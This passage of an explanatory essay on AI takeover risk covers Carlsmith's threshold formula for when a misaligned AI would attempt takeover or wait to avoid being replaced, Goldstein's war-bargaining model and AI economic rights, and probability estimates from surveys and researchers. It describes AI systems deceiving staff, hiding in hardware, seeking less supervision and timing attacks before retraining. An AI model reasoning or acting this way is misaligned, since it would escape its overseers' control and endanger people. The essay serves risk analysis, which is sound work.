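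The outcome would also depend on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs. A model that requires 64 specialised chips can hide in far fewer places than one that runs on a laptop, and governments could track most large groups of such chips if they prepared. This advantage may not last. By Tadepalli's figures, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the hardware needed for a given level of ability shrank at the same pace, a model that takes 64 chips today would fit on one in about four and a half years.

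## Whether an AI would try, and how likely people judge a takeover

An AI that expected to lose a fight against people would have a reason not to start one. So even an AI with unwanted aims might cooperate for years, or permanently, depending on what it stood to gain and lose.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) observed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a misaligned AI might behave well long after its release because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk of detection. He has since analysed the choice to seek power more closely, partly because he thinks arguments for AI risk, including his own, had neglected it. In his later account, an AI would attempt a takeover only if it could make and carry out long plans, considered takeover among them, and cared about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to seize power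 and use it. Gallow's milk-fetching superintelligence would not meet the last condition.

For an AI that meets these conditions, an attempt is a gamble. Let W be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and C the value of cooperating. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. This is more than C only if

p > (C − F) / (W − F)

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 100 and F is 0. If cooperating is worth 20, the AI will try only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If cooperating is worth 60, the chance must be above 60 percent. If cooperating is worth no more than failure, the AI will try however small its chance of success. An AI that expects its developers to delete it tomorrow might be in that position.

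Fear of failure also raises the threshold. If C is 20 but failure is worth −100, the AI needs a 60 percent chance of success. Reluctance to use the necessary means raises the threshold too. An AI that counts deceiving people as a loss of 30, whether or not the deception works, would need a 50 percent chance instead of 20 percent. If it counted that loss as more than 80, it would not try even if it were certain to succeed.

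Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely heavily on an AI that could take over easily and in many different ways. For such an AI, F hardly matters because failure is so unlikely, and even a slight preference for the world after a takeover is enough to make it try. Training it not to lie may not help, since it could look for a plan that doesn't involve anything it counts as lying. A weaker AI might have only one realistic plan, which requires hacking data centres and deceiving their staff. Developers could deter it with fairly crude training against hacking and deception, though too much inhibition would make it useless for ordinary work.

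The formula assumes that the AI judges its chances well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often misjudged theirs, and an overconfident AI might attempt a takeover too early. An AI might also begin without planning a takeover. It might seek a little more computing power or a little less supervision, and later find that it had enough computing power and freedom to go further.

### Waiting or acting early

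An AI that expects to grow stronger has to weigh that gain against the chance that its developers will retrain or replace it first.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, and failing or being replaced is worth nothing. The AI has a 25 percent chance of success now and would have an 80 percent chance in two years. Trying now is worth 25, and waiting is worth 80 times the chance that the AI will still be running with the same aims in two years. Waiting is therefore better only if that chance is above about 31 percent. An AI whose developers replace their models every few months would do better to try now, even though it would probably fail.

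Frequent replacement could therefore make attempts more common but less dangerous. An early failure would warn people, and Carlsmith thinks they might respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Some countries cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans. He thinks that even if AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure, people might still be able to contain them and correct the fault.

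He also describes how this could go wrong. In a fast takeoff, people would have little time to learn from one failure before a much stronger system arrived. Safer methods might cost more or produce less capable AI, putting careful developers at a disadvantage. Good behaviour by the remaining systems would prove little, because a patient AI and a trustworthy one would behave alike. If another system's attack threw society into disorder, the patient AI's chance of success might suddenly rise above its threshold.

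### Why both sides might choose a war that both would lose

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this idea from research on wars between states to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's.

Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 1. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to each side. Both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 0.4, so many deals are possible.

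That room for a deal disappears if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70 percent, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AIs. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and no earlier war of this kind exists to learn from. Both sides would have reason to bluff, and some officials might assume that a machine could not win.

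Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may fight because the balance of power is changing. Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of winning now but will have only a 20 percent chance in a later period of the same length, and a war now would settle both periods. Fighting now is worth 0.56 to people in each period, or 1.12 in total. If they make peace and keep 0.7 now, they can hope for at most 0.36 later, because the AI could then get 0.64 by fighting. Peace is worth no more than 1.06, so people do better by attacking. The AI might foresee this and strike first. To keep the peace, it would have to concede more now or promise generous terms for later, when it would have the power to break the promise.

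Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift in power. A dispute between people and an AI might also be over a source of power. An AI that accepts an off switch weakens its position in every later dispute, as do people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement shifts some power to the AI.

He also fears that such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a border because both sides could recognise the limit and had similar things to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians to lose. In his numerical example, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

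### Trade and legal rights

Goldstein proposes better measurement of what AIs can do, a cap on increases in their abilities, and a place for AIs in democratic politics. In separate work with a law professor, he argues for giving AIs economic rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. These rights are meant to protect people, whatever AIs themselves may deserve. An AI that can earn and keep money has something to lose by fighting, and the gains from trade would far exceed those from war. In the threshold formula, trade raises C. If C rises from 20 to 60, an AI that needed more than a 20 percent chance of winning before it would fight now needs more than 60 percent.

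The same rights could raise the AI's chance of a successful attack, because it could use its money to buy chips and pay people to help. If that chance rose from 15 percent without rights to 65 percent with them, the AI would cooperate without rights but attack once it had them, despite having three times as much to lose.

People might also have nothing left to sell to AIs. If AIs could do every job better and more cheaply, they might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use than by trading with them. Those who expect AIs to trade reply that people would still own capital and that AIs would want secure property rights. Few people over 80 still work, but societies do not confiscate their savings, partly because younger people expect to grow old. An AI would also become obsolete when better models arrived, so it might support laws that protect those who can no longer compete.

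This gives AIs a good reason to respect one another's property, but their laws, like the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom describes, might leave people out.

AIs might also gain nearly all wealth and power lawfully, by outcompeting people. Some who expect this do not consider it a disaster, since people could end up far richer than today. Others think it would be about as bad as a violent takeover, because people would have lost nearly all influence over the future.

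Goldstein says his model does not apply to AIs that are vastly stronger than people. Such AIs would have no need to bargain. Trade and rights would therefore matter most before superintelligence arrived, while both sides could still lose a war. Afterwards, they would protect people only if the AIs still had a reason to keep their promises.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Some researchers have tried to put a probability on the whole danger. The best-known attempt to do so step by step is in Carlsmith's 2021 report. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

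| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
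| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. His argument doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single winner, so it covers more ways of losing control than one system suddenly seizing power.

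Some of the premises now look more likely than they did in 2021. Someone who thinks that people will certainly build such systems, and that the incentives are strong, can leave out the first two premises. The probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10 percent. AI progress alone could therefore double the original estimate, even if nobody changed their mind about how hard it is to make AI safe.

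Carlsmith did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the final estimate misleadingly low, as it can with the steps of a takeover plan. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any premise almost certain, and when they judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine what the earlier ones imply. For example, an AI that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions would probably be more capable than the one they first had in mind.

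Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Multiplied together, these again gave about 5 percent, though he admitted he had grown used to his earlier numbers. A shorter argument can also mislead, because it may hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

His total is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. If five independent routes to disaster each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. But real routes are not independent, because most of them require very capable AI and a failure to contain it. The combined figure should therefore be lower than 23 percent, and anyone who adds up the routes separately will count the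 same danger several times.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys differ in the outcomes and periods they cover. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey mentioned at the beginning, of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. The survey is one of four rounds that Katja Grace has led since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. A forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, gives the median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction as about 5 percent. Goldstein cites the same survey for a median of at least 10 percent. The researchers were asked about such outcomes in more than one way, which may explain the difference.

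The most recent detailed forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another survey, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, of more than 270 experts. The highest estimates come from a February 2026 survey of 59 people who attended a small meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk.

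| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Something as bad as human extinction | About 5% |
| Forecasting institute's AI experts, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10 percent of people within five years, at some time before 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, 10% if it is rapid |
| MIT initiative's experts | AI causes over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses in the next five years, without further safeguards | 10% |
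| Existential-risk meeting, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100 | 25% |

None of the first three questions is about takeover. Under the forecasting institute's definition, a terrorist's AI-designed virus could count as a catastrophe, but a bloodless takeover would not. The MIT threshold is far lower, since Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion. The meeting's question comes closest, but most people who attend such a meeting already think the danger deserves their attention. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

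The forecasting institute's panel usefully separates the danger from the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate for the rapid scenario is 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity. This is much the same question as whether AIs would make early, failed takeover attempts.

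A median can also obscure how much people disagree. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, the middle 90 percent of estimates for extinction through AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, even excluding the seven people who answered zero.

Surveys of the public use looser wording. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. Of those polled, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said the same of AI becoming too advanced for people to control. "Somewhat likely" could mean 10 percent to one person and 60 percent to another, so the poll measures worry better than probability. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) covers a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI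 researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, and someone could hold it whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 50 percent.

### Individual estimates

The estimate that drew the most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, saying that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed in a social media post and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his estimate correctly in its text, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which would make the date about six years earlier.

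Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than the forecasting panel's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave a more than 10 percent chance that it would kill everyone by about 2036. He knows more than most people about how Anthropic's models behave, but in the post he gave the number as his own opinion and did not derive it from a quantitative model or data.

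Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in the same week that 10 percent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes his caveat that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton was endorsing a figure already in the news, so his remark is weak independent support for it. Nate Soares calls everyone's death the most likely outcome. A collection of only the statements that make headlines would miss the many researchers who think the chance is tiny and see no reason to announce it.

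### What the numbers are worth

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction fails this test. Survival to 2036 would be consistent with the estimate, which gives it a 90 percent chance, and after extinction nobody would be left to check.

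The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that seemingly precise numbers distract from examining how a catastrophe would actually happen. It finds an inconsistency in the RAND study of extinction, since an AI with enough hidden industry to heat the climate might also make more warheads. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, since a nuclear war that killed billions would be unthinkable even if some people survived.

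Carlsmith gives numbers because he thinks vague wording is worse. "Significant risk" can mean 1 percent or 50 percent, and people who prepare for a danger or ignore it are relying on some estimate of its probability, even if they don't state one. His six premises also let readers see where they disagree. Two people may both estimate 5 percent for different reasons, one because they think dangerous AI is unlikely and the other because they think people would probably contain it.

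Some related forecasts can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. If one occurs, the experts and superforecasters think it is as likely to happen by 2035 as later. A long period without such an event would be evidence that they had overestimated the danger from unreliable or misused AI, but weaker evidence about an AI that was waiting for a better chance of success.
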